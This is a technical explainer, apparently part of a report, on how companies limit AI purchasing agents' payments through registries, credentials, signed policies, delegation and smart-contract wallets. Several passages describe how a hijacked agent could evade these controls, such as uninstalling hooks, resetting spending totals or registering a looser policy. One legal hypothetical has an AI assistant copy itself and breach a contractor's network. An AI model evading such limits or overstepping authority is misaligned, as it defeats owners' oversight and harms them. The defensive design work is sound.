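Xiong and colleagues propose a standard test for whether an agent is active, so that search tools can hide placeholders. They also suggest defining a unit and a permitted range for each tag, and replacing the plain average with a median or trimmed mean. They would limit how much one reviewer can contribute, after finding a reviewer on Base who had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

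They would require each rating to refer to a payment or task that the protocol can verify, so that feedback reflects real dealings. Failing that, the registry could count ratings with and without such a reference separately. Influence would cost more as the value at stake rose, perhaps through a deposit that the reviewer loses if a dispute shows the rating to be false. The registry would also limit the influence of each funding group and extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every address in the owner's group.

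The researchers did not build or test these changes. Defined ranges and robust averages look like clear improvements, but the others have weaknesses. A verified payment shows that money moved, but the payer and the recipient could be the same party. Limits by funding group would repeat any grouping errors in the study, so honest customers of a large exchange might have to share one small vote. As an alternative, the researchers suggest grouping reviewers by attested identity, which requires someone outside the registry to vouch for them.

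### Credentials, expiry and revocation

A verifiable credential is a statement signed by that outside party, the issuer. Under the World Wide Web Consortium's standard, the holder keeps the credential and presents it to whoever needs to verify it. In the supplier example, the screening firm would issue a credential that records which key the supplier controls and when the firm last checked the sanctions lists.

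Before paying, the company's software would verify the firm's signature with the firm's public key. It would check that the credential had not expired and that the firm had not revoked it. It would also send the supplier a fresh random number to sign with the key named in the credential, because otherwise anyone who had copied the credential could present it.

None of these steps shows that the screening firm does its job well, so the company has to decide which issuers it trusts, and for which statements. It might accept a bank's statement about who owns an account but not that bank's opinion of a supplier's goods. If it accepted credentials from any issuer, a dishonest supplier could create an issuer and sign its own credentials.

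An expiry date limits how long an outdated statement can do harm. If a credential lasts 30 days and the government sanctions the supplier on the second day, the credential still appears valid for four more weeks. A 24-hour credential reduces that period to at most a day, but the firm has to reissue it every day, and payments stop if its service fails.

Revocation lets the issuer withdraw a credential before it expires. The issuer usually publishes a status list, and verifiers look up the credential's entry. The delay depends on how often the issuer rechecks its information and how often verifiers download the list. If the firm rescreens its clients every six hours and the company downloads the status list every hour, the company could still pay a supplier up to seven hours after sanctions took effect. The company must also decide what to do when the list is unavailable. Refusing payment is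 safer for a sanctions rule, but it lets anyone who can take the list offline halt the company's payments.

### Showing who authorised the agent

A credential for the company doesn't show that the company sent this particular agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) addresses this gap by extending OpenID Connect, which websites use for shared logins, and OAuth 2.0, which they use to give one application access to another. In this framework, an online service can check three signed pieces of data, called tokens, which are unrelated to blockchain tokens.

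The user's ID token identifies the person. The agent-ID token describes the agent, including its capabilities and limitations. The delegation token links the two by recording that the user has authorised the agent, for what purposes and until when. A supplier could trace an order to the company and refuse one outside the agent's authority. Because the delegation token is separate, the company could withdraw it from a faulty agent without replacing the user's ID token.

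The approach relies on existing identity providers, whereas ERC-8004 lets anyone register without permission. Providers can exclude people and see some of what their users do. They can also check a user's legal identity, and a court can order them to disclose it, so their tokens are more useful to a supplier trying to collect a debt.

In the *ERC-8004* thread, the developers of OmniClaw, a payment tool for agents, report the same gap between identity and authority. They say the ERC-8004 registry helped establish who an agent was but not whether it was "allowed to spend my money right now". They put that decision in a separate policy engine that the agent can't bypass.

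### Checking a credential inside a contract

In the examples so far, ordinary software checks the credential, and whoever runs it could skip the check. ERC-3643, a standard for permissioned tokens, puts the check inside the token's contract. Issuers use these tokens for assets such as company shares, which the law may restrict to certain investors.

Under ERC-3643, each investor has an on-chain identity contract containing signed claims, such as a verification firm's statement that it has confirmed the investor's identity. The investor's documents can stay off-chain. The token's issuer keeps a list of required claims and a list of the firms it trusts to make each one. When someone transfers the token, the token's contract finds the recipient's identity contract and checks that it contains every required claim, and that a trusted firm signed each one and has not revoked it. A separate compliance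 contract applies further rules, such as a maximum number of investors. If any check fails, the transfer reverts.

The check covers every ordinary transfer by every holder, so it comes close to complete mediation for that token. An ordinary stablecoin has no such check. The company could add one to the smart contract that holds its money, but that check would cover only the company's own payments. The token's issuer has considerable power, because it chooses the trusted firms and can authorise administrators to freeze holdings or force transfers.

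ERC-3643 checks whether the recipient may hold the token, but it was not designed to check whether an AI agent may send it. The draft ERC-8226, which its developers presented in the same forum thread, would add that check. The token contract would apply its usual eligibility rules to the principal, then consult a registry to see whether the agent had a current mandate from that principal and was acting within the mandate's limits on amount and time.

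Another participant pointed out that a regulated custodian often holds the key that signs a company's payments. The payment history then builds up under the custodian's key, and the company loses that history if it changes custodian. The ERC-8226 draft also addresses this problem, because the token would identify the principal from the mandate instead of from the signing key.

### What a valid credential proves

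If every check succeeds, the supplier knows that someone with the right private key responded to its request. It also knows which issuer made the statement, that nobody has altered it, and that it had not expired or been listed as revoked when the supplier checked. The supplier still relies on the issuer for the statement to be true, and a thief with the key would pass the same checks.

The supplier doesn't know which model is running. An AI developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion pointed out that the LLM is not part of the agent's signature, even though changing it can change the agent's behaviour considerably. The company could replace the model or rewrite its prompt and keep the same key, token and credentials. Feedback ratings from last month may also describe a model the company has since replaced. The earlier ERC-8004 draft states that the registry can link a file to an agent but can't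 guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

A TEE can narrow this uncertainty by proving that certain code ran on certain hardware. But if that code sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, the proof covers only the code, not the model. Even a supplier that knew the exact model couldn't predict what the model would do after reading a hostile email. The company therefore should not raise the $2,000 cap just because an agent or supplier has good credentials.

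### Registered companies run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law needs its own way to identify agents. In its hypothetical example, a user asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and together they route traffic through a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that approved the route.

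Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an agent's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Thick identity lets the law impose a penalty that affects the agent's behaviour. A single key shared by 17 copies of an agent might be enough to find the user but wouldn't show which copy made the decision.

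The proposed solution is the "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued, but AI systems would run it and identifiable humans would have to own it. An action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could delegate narrower permissions to other AIs.

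The certificate leads back to the owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues think owners' liability alone is too weak. An owner may be abroad, dead or insolvent, and even a careful one can't review every decision without losing the benefit of delegation. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a legal system in which only the employer can be held liable when an employee attacks someone, even though the employer often couldn't have known and the employee could have refrained.

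An A-corp would own the money and computing power that the AIs running it need for whatever goals they have, so a court could set those goals back by ordering it to pay damages. According to Arbel and colleagues, these AIs would therefore avoid causing harm and would share control only with AIs that had similar goals. A-corps that did this badly would run out of resources, and the survivors would tend to act as coherent units.

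This reverses the position of the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expected them to be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues believe voluntary adoption would not be enough and suggest legal mandates at points such as access to US markets and computing power.

The argument for thin identity is stronger. The certificate would name a human owner, which an ERC-8004 registration does not, and a supplier could refuse orders that come without one. It would help less with harms that don't require anyone's agreement, because an AI breaking into a network has no reason to present a certificate. The argument for thick identity is theoretical, with no experiments to support it. It depends on AIs having stable goals that money helps them pursue, and on badly run A-corps failing before they do serious damage.

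Claimants can also recover only what an A-corp owns, unless its owners were themselves at fault. If an A-corp has $500, its AIs can lose at most $500, and if registration is cheap, an owner could assign risky work to an A-corp with almost no assets. Ordinary companies create the same problem, which is one reason those in some industries must carry insurance or hold minimum capital. A supplier offering credit to an A-corp would need to check its balance as well as its certificate, or ask for a deposit.

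## Writing and signing the policy

Once the company can identify its agent and its suppliers, it has to write the agent's limits in a form that software can check. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines such a form for Ethereum. The company registers a policy with a smart-contract wallet, an account whose spending rules are code. The agent signs each action it proposes, and the wallet carries out only the actions that comply with the policy. The standard is now final, so developers have a fixed text to build on.

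### The supplier example, field by field

| Field | Entry for the supplier example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| policyId | A unique identifier | Distinguishes this policy from others |
| agentAddress | The purchasing agent's address | Shows whose signature to check |
| agentId | The agent's number in the ERC-8004 registry | Used to look up the agent's risk score |
| ownerAddress | The company's address | Records who delegated the authority |
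| allowedActions | "transfer" | Lists permitted actions |
| allowedContracts | The stablecoin's contract | Lists contracts the agent may call |
| blockedContracts | None | Lists contracts the agent may not call |
| maxValuePerTx | Meant to be $2,000 | Caps one transaction |
| maxValuePerDay (optional) | Meant to be $2,000 | Caps one day's total |
| validAfter, validUntil | Two times, 30 days apart | Set the start and end |
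| minVerificationScore | 20 | Sets the acceptable risk score |

Several of the company's terms don't fit these fields. A stablecoin is a smart contract that records how much each holder owns. To pay a supplier, the wallet calls this contract and puts the supplier's address and the amount in the call data, the instructions that accompany the call. The wallet calls the same contract whoever receives the money, so the list of allowed contracts can't prevent payments to anyone other than the three suppliers.

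The caps have a similar problem. Both are in wei, the smallest unit of ether, Ethereum's own currency. A stablecoin payment normally sends no ether, so its value in wei is zero and it passes any cap. To enforce the $2,000 limit, the wallet would have to read the amount from the call data, and the standard has no rule for that. If a wallet applied the fields literally, the agent could send the company's whole stablecoin balance to a stranger.

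There is also no weekly limit. A daily cap of $2,000 allows $14,000 in seven days, and a daily cap low enough to keep the week under $10,000 would block a single $2,000 payment. The company would need extra code for the weekly cap, the recipients and the stablecoin amounts.

The last field, minVerificationScore, has a misleading name because it sets the maximum risk score the wallet may accept. A companion standard, *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), defines the score, which runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores being safer. The wallet must reject an agent whose score exceeds the field's value. A developer who trusted the name might write the wallet to reject scores below 20 instead, which would turn away the safest agents and accept the riskiest.

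In the *ERC-8196* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer who had built a wallet to the standard said this part was the easiest to get backwards. He also made his wallet treat an agent without a score as a 100. Otherwise the agent would get zero, the best possible score, because a contract's storage returns zero for any entry that nobody has set. He offered to write a clarifying note and a test, but Cronian replied that the text already specifies the rule.

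Even a wallet that reads the score correctly can miss a serious warning. The score is the mean of up to five checks, including checks of the agent's code, website and wallet history. If four checks return 0 and the wallet check returns 100, the mean is 20 and the agent passes. Cronian and Johnson require wallets to reject an agent whose wallet check finds malicious activity, whatever its overall score. However, the function for looking up the score returns only the overall number. ERC-8126 also makes that function optional, although ERC-8196 depends on it.

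### What the agent signs

Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, in *EIP 712*, standardised how software turns a message with several fields into something a key can sign. The software first hashes a line of text that names the type of message and lists its fields. It then hashes the result together with the values of the fields, which gives the message hash. Separately, it hashes a description of where the signature should count, called the domain. This usually includes the application's name, the number of the blockchain and the address of the contract that will check the signature. The agent signs the digest

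digest = H(0x1901 ‖ domain hash ‖ message hash),

where H is Ethereum's usual hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and 0x1901 is a fixed prefix that marks the data as typed. The wallet recomputes the digest from the fields it receives and works out which address signed it. If someone has changed $1,800 to $1,900, the digest is different, the signature no longer leads to the agent's address, and the wallet refuses.

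In ERC-8196, the signed message includes three fields that prevent misuse. The nonce is a number that the wallet accepts only once. Without it, anyone who copied a signed $2,000 payment could resubmit it until some cap stopped them. The expiry time prevents someone, such as the company that hosts the agent, from holding back a signed payment and submitting it weeks later. The policy hash ties the action to one registered policy, so nobody can submit the action under a looser policy, and the action fails if its policy has been revoked.

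The chain ID in the domain prevents a replay on another network. If an attacker hijacks the agent, none of these fields helps. The agent will sign a new payment with a fresh nonce, the right policy hash and a valid expiry time, and only the policy's limits will restrict that payment.

Typed signing also lets a wallet show a person what they are approving. Cronian and Johnson give the example of a prompt that names the agent and the blockchain instead of displaying a hash. For a stablecoin payment under ERC-8196, however, the readable fields would be the stablecoin's contract and a value of zero. The supplier and the amount would be in the call data, which a person can't read unless the wallet decodes it.

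The agent's signature also covers the action's name and an expiry time, but the wallet's execute function receives neither, so the wallet can't recompute the digest. The developer in the thread took the name from the call data, whose first four bytes identify the function being called. This is safer than trusting the agent's label, because the agent can't label a payment as something else. But another developer might use a different name for the same function, and software that signs correctly for one wallet would then fail with the other. A wallet could use the policy's end date as the missing expiry time, but then a signed payment that nobody had submitted could stay usable for the full 30 days.

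The developer found no public conformance tests that would settle such questions. He also asked whether a wallet must check the ERC-8004 registry, as an earlier draft on Ethereum's website required. Cronian said it did not have to, and that a reference implementation existed and would be published.

### Passing on part of the authority

The purchasing agent may delegate some of the buying to a second agent. The safest arrangement lets each holder narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. Macaroons, a kind of access token that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, do this with a chain of keyed hashes, which only someone with a secret key can compute.

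Suppose the company issues the purchasing agent a macaroon that allows payments of up to $2,000 to the three suppliers. The company computes a tag for it with a secret key. The purchasing agent wants a sub-agent to buy market data, so it adds the conditions "only supplier B" and "at most $500". It computes a new tag for each, using the previous tag as the key, and passes on the macaroon with only the last tag. The sub-agent can't remove a condition because it can't compute the earlier tags from the last one. It can add "at most $5,000", but whoever checks the macaroon requires every condition to hold, so the limit stays at $500.

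Two Ethereum proposals support delegation from smart-contract wallets. ERC-7710 defines how an agent redeems a delegation through a contract, and ERC-7715 defines how an application asks a wallet for permissions. Authority narrows along a chain of delegations only if the redeeming contract checks every link. ERC-8196 also defines a signed delegation message, but none of its functions accepts one.

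Narrowing each delegation does not limit total spending. If the purchasing agent gave three sub-agents $4,000 a week each, each would have less than the purchasing agent's own $10,000, but together they could spend $12,000. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) addresses this with a protocol that puts an isolated program between an agent and its signing key. The program reserves a sub-agent's budget out of its parent's remaining budget and charges each payment to both. Unlike a macaroon, an AESP delegation needs the owner's signature, so an agent can't create a sub-agent by itself.

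*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a framework that narrows how long an agent's authority lasts. The owner signs a "standing delegation" for an agent that runs periodically, but this can't authorise any action directly. At the start of each run, the system derives from it a short-lived task delegation with a narrower scope and a reference to the owner's latest rules. If the owner lowered a cap on Tuesday, an agent that runs every Monday would work under the new cap the following Monday without anyone reauthorising it. A thief who copied a task delegation would have little time to use it.

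### When several policies apply

Suppose the company keeps its routine policy, with a $2,000 cap, and adds a second policy that lets the agent pay supplier A up to $5,000 for an annual licence. The agent then asks to pay supplier A $3,000. Whether the payment goes through depends on how the system combines policies.

AESP applies eight checks to each policy in turn, covering the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the method, whether a first payment needs review, the remaining balance and the budget. The program signs if any one policy passes all eight. The second policy allows the $3,000, so the payment goes through regardless of the routine cap. Wang chose this rule so that each policy could grant a separate power, and acknowledges that the most permissive matching policy decides the outcome.

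One broad policy can therefore undo many careful ones. AESP increases this danger by treating an empty list of recipients as no restriction. If a clerk deleted suppliers from a policy one at a time, removing the last name would let the agent pay anyone. Saltzer and Schroeder advised the opposite, that an omission should block access. Limits also apply separately to each currency, so a limit of $10,000 a week in each of two stablecoins allows $20,000 a week in total. However, AESP refuses to approve a payment in a currency for which the policy sets no limit.

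Cedar, a policy language developed at Amazon, uses deny-overrides, which means it allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The outcome depends on how the company words the routine cap. If it wrote "permit payments up to $2,000", that rule doesn't apply to a $3,000 payment, and the licence policy permits it. If it wrote "forbid payments over $2,000", Cedar denies the payment even though the licence policy permits it. A hard cap therefore has to be a prohibition, and the company would need to write the licence into it as an exception.

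AgentBound is stricter. It collects a verdict of permit, review or deny from each of three authorities: the delegation, the owner's signed rules (which Kaul and colleagues call a "constitution"), and a "site action contract", which describes what the action does on the receiving website, including whether it is reversible. AgentBound applies the most restrictive verdict. The action must also satisfy the constraints of all three authorities, and all the duties they impose apply.

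If the delegation permits an $1,800 payment but the constitution requires review above $1,500, a person has to approve it. If the delegation denies a $2,500 payment, a person can't override the denial, and the company has to change the delegation. In AESP, by contrast, a request that fails every policy goes to the owner, who may approve it. A $2,000 cap in AESP therefore only determines when the agent has to ask, and how well it protects the company depends on how carefully the owner reviews requests. Wang warns that someone who receives 50 requests in half an hour may start approving them without reading.

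AgentBound's rule suits hard limits better, although one outdated restriction can block legitimate work until somebody finds it. Neither system has performance evidence yet. Wang has published a plan to test AESP on 1,000 unauthorised and 500 legitimate requests, and aims to block at least 90% of the unauthorised ones automatically. About 50 of the unauthorised requests pass all eight checks individually and are harmful only in combination. Kaul and colleagues have also described a benchmark but have not reported results.

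AgentBound produces a signed receipt for each decision. In one example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. The delegation permits it, but version 3 of the constitution requires review. The receipt records both verdicts, the final verdict of review, and the need for human approval. It also identifies the exact versions of the rules. The agent signs first, and the AgentBound service then signs the whole record, including the agent's signature, so a later change to either part is detectable.

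An auditor with the receipt and the old rules can rerun the decision and check whether the result is the same. A matching result would show that the service applied the rules correctly to the facts it recorded, but not that those facts were true. An action that bypassed the service would have no receipt.

### Policy Cards

An ERC-8196 policy covers what a wallet can check. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a broader document for organisations that must also show regulators how they control an agent. A Policy Card is a structured file with ten sections. One contains rules that allow an action, deny it or send it to a person. Others list duties (such as notifying users), the records to keep, performance targets and the procedure for changing the card.

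Another section links the card to three assurance frameworks: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI systems, and the EU AI Act's requirements for technical documentation and monitoring after release. Each link is a code for a clause or function. An auditor could use the codes to find the part of the card that addresses a requirement, but a code is only the card author's claim that the requirement is addressed. The accompanying validator requires at least one code for each framework but does not check whether the control is adequate.

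Mavračić's example for a bank's payment agent shows how a card can pass validation and still be unclear. The main rules that the paper prints for it are, in simplified form:

- allow a payment of up to 2,000 to a known payee if the customer has passed identity checks and the risk score is below 0.70;
- send a payment to a person if the risk score is 0.70 or more, if the customer's location doesn't match, or if it is a first payment to this payee of 1,000 or more;
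- deny a payment if identity checks fail, if there is a sanctions match, or if the account is suspected of passing on stolen money.

A low-risk payment of 500 to a known payee from an unexpected location matches both the first rule and the second. A first payment of 500 to a new payee and a low-risk payment of 2,500 to a known payee cannot match any of these rules. Further rules in the full card might cover these cases. If they don't, the enforcement software needs a rule for conflicts and a default for gaps, and two banks with the same card could choose different ones. If the default is to deny, a new payee could receive 1,000 after a person's approval but never 500, which the author probably did not intend.

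Mavračić also suggests that the agent could read and enforce its own card. A card used that way is only another instruction to the model, but it becomes a limit when a gateway outside the agent applies the same rules.

### From prose to code

Someone must translate a company's written rules into code. The policy language Cedar is designed for decisions about who may do what to which resource. Rego, Open Policy Agent's language, is more general and lets policy writers define their own rules for combining policies. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a governance platform in which an LLM translates regulations and internal rules into Rego, and argues that this makes the rules transparent, traceable to their source and auditable.

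Traceability helps a reviewer find the sentence behind a line of code, but the line can still be wrong. Even "$10,000 a week" can be coded in several ways. If the code uses fixed weeks, the agent can spend $10,000 on the last day of one week and another $10,000 the next morning. If it uses a rolling seven-day window, as AESP does, the second payment has to wait. If the fixed weeks are counted from the policy's first day, the maximum over 30 days is $50,000 either way, so a test that checked only the 30-day total would not detect the difference. A model that translated the sentence would have to use one reading, and its output might not show that others were possible.

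A company that uses a model for this work should measure errors by the code's decisions. It could write a set of sample payments, have the people responsible for the rule decide each one, and compare their answers with the code's. It should count wrongly allowed payments separately from wrongly refused ones, because an overall error rate combines the two. If new payees were rare in the sample, the overall rate could also be low even though the code was wrong about every one of them.

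Automated analysis can find errors that samples miss. Cedar's designers left out features such as loops so that a program called a solver can check every possible request at once. The company could use it to check whether any payment matches no rule, and the solver would produce a case such as the first payment of 500. It could also check whether a new version of the policy allows anything that the old one refused. This is especially useful before signing an amendment, because a reader can miss the effects of a small edit to one condition. But a solver only compares formal rules with each other or with a formal question, so someone who knows whether the company meant a fixed week or a rolling one has to check the policy before the company signs.

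### Who may sign an amendment

In the ERC-8196 thread, Cronian explains that nobody can edit a registered policy. To change a limit, the owner registers a new policy and can separately revoke the old one. The agent chooses which policy hash to put in each action, so if the company lowers its cap from $2,000 to $1,000 but forgets to revoke the old policy, the agent can keep using the old cap until that policy expires. If the wallet counts daily spending separately for each policy, the agent could also use both allowances. The company should therefore revoke the old policy first and accept a short period in which the agent can't pay.

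Another participant in the thread pointed out that tying actions to a policy is secure only if nobody can register a malicious policy. The standard doesn't specify who may call the function that registers policies. If a wallet let the agent call it, a hijacked agent could register a policy with a very high cap and sign a payment under it. The payment would then pass every later check. The wallet should accept policies only from the owner's key, which should be stored where the agent can't reach it.

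In AESP, the agent can ask for a change to its policy, but the program that holds the signing key applies the change only with a signature from the owner's own device. Raising a budget, widening the policy's scope or clearing the list of recipients also requires a fingerprint or face scan. Adding a recipient or extending the end date requires an ordinary confirmation. Wang's eight types of change do not include adding a blockchain or a payment method, although either would give the agent more power.

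Keeping the owner's key from the agent is not enough, because the agent could also get around the limits by altering the program's stored data. If it could reset the record of past spending, it could spend another $10,000 after each reset. Wang therefore requires the policies, the spending totals and any freeze on the agent to be stored where the agent can't change them. The program also reads the recipient and amount from the transaction itself instead of relying on the agent's description. An approval screen should do the same, or a hijacked agent could present a $5,000 payment to a stranger as a routine renewal.

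These protections all fail if an attacker controls the owner's device, a case Wang excludes from AESP's guarantees. A company can reduce that risk by requiring two officers to sign any change that gives the agent more power. Mavračić's banking card similarly treats an override without two-person approval as a critical failure.

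## Enforcing limits in a smart-contract wallet

A signed policy protects the company only if something blocks the payments it forbids. An ordinary Ethereum account can't do this, because the network accepts any transaction signed with the account's one private key. *EIP-4337* (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) proposed using a smart contract as the account, so that the contract's code determines which requests go through. The proposal, now known as ERC-4337, needs no change to Ethereum's protocol. Its central contract, the EntryPoint, has been live on Ethereum's main network since 1 March 2023, according to Alchemy.

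### One payment from request to transfer

In the supplier example, the company moves its stablecoins into such a wallet and creates a session key, which gives the agent limited, temporary access to the wallet. The company records the key's permissions in the wallet. The key works for 30 days and can call only the stablecoin's transfer function, pay only the three suppliers, and send at most $2,000 per payment. The agent's software holds the session key. The company keeps the owner's key, which can change these permissions, where the agent can't reach it.

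Supplier A then sends an invoice for $1,800.

1. The agent's software prepares a "UserOperation", a request that contains the wallet's address, the transfer instructions, a nonce and the highest fee the wallet will pay. It signs the request with the session key.
2. The software sends the request to a bundler, a party that collects such requests and submits them to the network. The bundler simulates the wallet's checks and drops the request if they fail.
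3. The bundler puts several requests into one transaction and sends it to the EntryPoint.
4. The EntryPoint calls each wallet's validation function. The company's wallet checks the signature, then reads the call data and compares the function, recipient and amount with the key's permissions.
5. After validating all the requests, the EntryPoint calls each wallet again to execute them. The company's wallet calls the stablecoin contract, which moves $1,800 to supplier A. The EntryPoint then repays the bundler for gas.

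If the agent requests $3,000, validation fails and no money moves. Even if a bundler submits the request anyway, the EntryPoint must not execute an operation that failed validation. The company therefore doesn't have to trust bundlers to enforce its limits, although a bundler can delay or ignore a payment. But it must trust the EntryPoint's code, because the wallet acts on calls from that contract.

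### Checks that have to wait until execution

Some rules can't run in the validation step. A bundler pays for gas up front and gets the money back only if the request is still valid when it reaches the blockchain. Ethereum's design notes therefore require a validated request to remain valid as long as the account's state hasn't changed. The 2021 draft of ERC-4337 barred validation code from reading the clock or other contracts' changeable data.

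The wallet can still enforce the end date during validation by returning a start and end time for the EntryPoint to check. The weekly cap is harder to enforce there because the wallet has to determine which past payments fall within the week. The sanctions rule is similarly hard to enforce if an oracle posts the list in another contract. The wallet can run both checks in the execution step, where the restrictions on validation don't apply.

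Checking later costs money because the wallet still pays for gas when a payment fails during execution. An agent that kept retrying a payment over the weekly cap would use up the wallet's ether. The agent also sets the maximum fee in each request it signs, and fees don't count towards the $2,000 or $10,000 caps. The company should limit fees separately or use a "paymaster", a contract that pays the fees and can apply its own rules.

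The wallet should also check the weekly total and add the new payment to it in the same step. If it checked the total during validation but updated it during execution, two requests in one bundle could both pass and together exceed the limit, because the EntryPoint validates every request before it executes any. The draft told bundlers to include only one request per wallet, but a spending limit shouldn't depend on bundlers following that rule. If the wallet checks and updates the total during execution, a transfer that reverts also undoes the update.

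### Permission modules

The company doesn't have to write all this code itself. Ethereum's ERC-7579 standard defines how a wallet connects to modules, which are separate smart contracts that add functions to it. A *validator* module decides whether a request is valid. An *executor* can make the wallet carry out transactions, and a *fallback handler* answers calls that the wallet has no function for. A *hook* runs checks before and after execution. A validator could enforce the session key's permissions, and a hook could enforce the weekly cap.

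Putting every rule in the validator would leave a gap. If the company installed an executor to pay a monthly subscription, that module's payments wouldn't pass through the session key's validator. A hook can cover both routes, but hooks are optional in the standard, so the company has to confirm that its wallet runs the hook on every execution. The hook's check after execution can also catch bad results that nobody could have predicted from the request.

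The wallet must also block the session key from some of the wallet's own functions. If the key could uninstall modules, a hijacked agent could remove the hook and then spend freely. A wallet may accept several calls in one batch, so the module has to check each call as well as their total. Some wallets also allow a "delegatecall", which runs another contract's code as though it were the wallet's own and could overwrite the stored spending total. The safest permission for the supplier example allows only direct calls to the stablecoin's transfer function.

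A malicious hook can block every payment by reverting, and a malicious module can revert when the owner tries to uninstall it. But hooks can also protect a limit from its owner's mistakes. OpenZeppelin, which publishes widely used contract code, gives the example of a hook that prevents the removal of certain permissions.

### Wallet code for an ordinary account

A company with an ordinary account can add wallet code to it without moving its money to a new address. EIP-7702 has made this possible since Ethereum's Pectra upgrade of 7 May 2025, according to Chainstack. The account's owner signs an authorisation naming a contract, and the network records a pointer to that contract in the account. Calls to the account then run the contract's code with the account's balance and storage.

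The owner can also create keys with limited permissions. One example in Ethereum's specification is a key that can spend up to 1% of the account's balance a day. An agent that spent 1% of the remaining balance every day would spend about 26% of the original balance in 30 days. Unlike a fixed dollar cap, a percentage limit also rises when the company deposits more money.

The wallet code limits the session key but not the account's original private key. Anyone with the original key can still sign an ordinary transaction and send the whole balance anywhere. If the agent had that key before the company added the wallet code, the company would need to move the money to a new account, because it can't revoke the agent's copy.

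A draft Ethereum proposal would let an owner permanently disable the original key for ordinary transactions. However, some token contracts might still accept a permit signed with the disabled key. A permit is a signed message that lets someone else withdraw the owner's tokens, and the token's contract checks the signature itself.

### A week that starts on Monday

The simplest way to enforce the $10,000 weekly cap is to store a running total and reset it to zero at midnight every Monday. Suppose the agent makes five payments of $2,000 at 23:50 on Sunday. The total reaches $10,000, so the wallet rejects a sixth. The total resets at midnight, and at 00:10 the agent makes five more payments of $2,000. The ten payments move $20,000 in 20 minutes, and each is within both caps.

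The reset can also raise the monthly total. A 30-day permission that starts on a Sunday covers parts of six calendar weeks, so the agent could spend $60,000 instead of $50,000.

A rolling window like AESP's prevents this. The wallet stores the time and amount of each payment. When the agent requests *a* dollars, the wallet adds up the payments made in the previous seven days and allows the request only if

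*a* + (payments in the previous seven days) ≤ 10,000.

At 00:10 on Monday, the five payments from Sunday night still count, so the wallet rejects the sixth. The agent has to wait until 23:50 the following Sunday. The rule can occasionally be inconvenient, because if the company spends its whole allowance at 09:00 one Monday, a payment at 08:55 the next Monday fails.

The rolling window needs a storage slot for each payment, while the resetting counter needs only one 32-byte slot for its total and week number. At the prices set by Ethereum's Berlin upgrade in 2021, the first read of a slot in a transaction costs 2,100 gas, changing a filled slot costs about 5,000, and filling an empty one costs 22,100. The counter therefore costs about 5,000 gas per payment. With the rolling window, the fifth payment costs at least 30,500, because the wallet reads four entries and writes a new one. Reusing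 the slots of expired entries reduces this to about 13,400.

The difference is probably worth a few cents at most, judging by the transaction costs in the registry study. Small payments are a bigger problem. A cap of $10,000 a week allows 10,000 payments of $1, and for the last of these the wallet would have to read almost 10,000 entries, which would use nearly 21 million gas. A single Ethereum transaction may not use that much, so the agent's payments would stop with some of the allowance left.

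The company could limit the number of payments per week or store daily totals instead of individual payments. It would need eight totals, for today and the previous seven days. With only seven, the agent could spend $10,000 late one Sunday and another $10,000 just after the next Sunday begins, slightly more than six days later. Eight totals in cents and the date fit in a single slot, so storage takes about 5,000 gas again, but a payment can count against the cap for almost eight days instead of seven.

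### Limits enforced by the chain or by a provider

*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, classifies spending limits partly by where they are enforced. The simplest limit is a token allowance, which the company sets in the stablecoin's contract to let the agent's address withdraw up to a certain amount. An allowance of $10,000 caps the loss without any wallet code, but the agent can send the money to anyone, and the company has to renew the allowance every week. Programmable wallets can also enforce rules that depend on time or past spending.

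All of these limits are on-chain. A company can instead use a provider whose servers check each request and sign the transaction only if it complies. Another option, split-key custody, divides the signing key into shares and requires a set number of the holders to cooperate to produce a signature. A key can also be kept in secure hardware, such as the TEEs described earlier.

| Method | Who must be trusted | Rules it can express | Cost | Privacy |
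|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-contract wallet | Authors of the wallet, module and EntryPoint code; whoever has the owner's key | Recipients, amounts, times, totals and facts posted by an oracle | Gas for every check | Anyone can read the rules and totals |
| Provider's policy engine | The provider and anyone who can edit the policy | Almost anything, including private records and risk scores | Provider's fees, but no gas for checks | The provider sees the rules; the public sees only payments |
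| Split-key custody | Enough shareholders to block a forbidden payment | Whatever the shareholders' software checks | Coordination and delay | Shareholders see the requests they sign |
| Secure hardware | The hardware maker and the authors of the code inside | Whatever that code checks | Special machines and maintenance | Designed to hide data from the machine's operator |

Split keys and secure hardware mainly protect the key. Algithami describes split-key signing as a way to avoid a single point of compromise. Suppose a signature requires two of three shares, with one on the agent's server, one at a provider and one in the company's safe. The agent can't sign alone, so the provider can refuse a $3,000 payment. But a thief with the shares from the server and the safe could sign without the provider, and the blockchain would accept the signature because a signature doesn't show whether anyone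 checked the policy.

Secure hardware doesn't limit spending either unless the policy runs inside it. MetaMask keeps its agent wallets' keys in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a server so that agents can't access the user's main wallet. That prevents the agent from copying the key, but if the hardware signed every request, the agent could still make any transaction the key can authorize.

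A provider's checks must cover everything the key can sign. Cobo, a custody company, says its policy engine evaluates transfers, contract calls and requests to sign messages before signing them. Messages need checking too because a signed permit can authorise a withdrawal without the agent sending a transaction.

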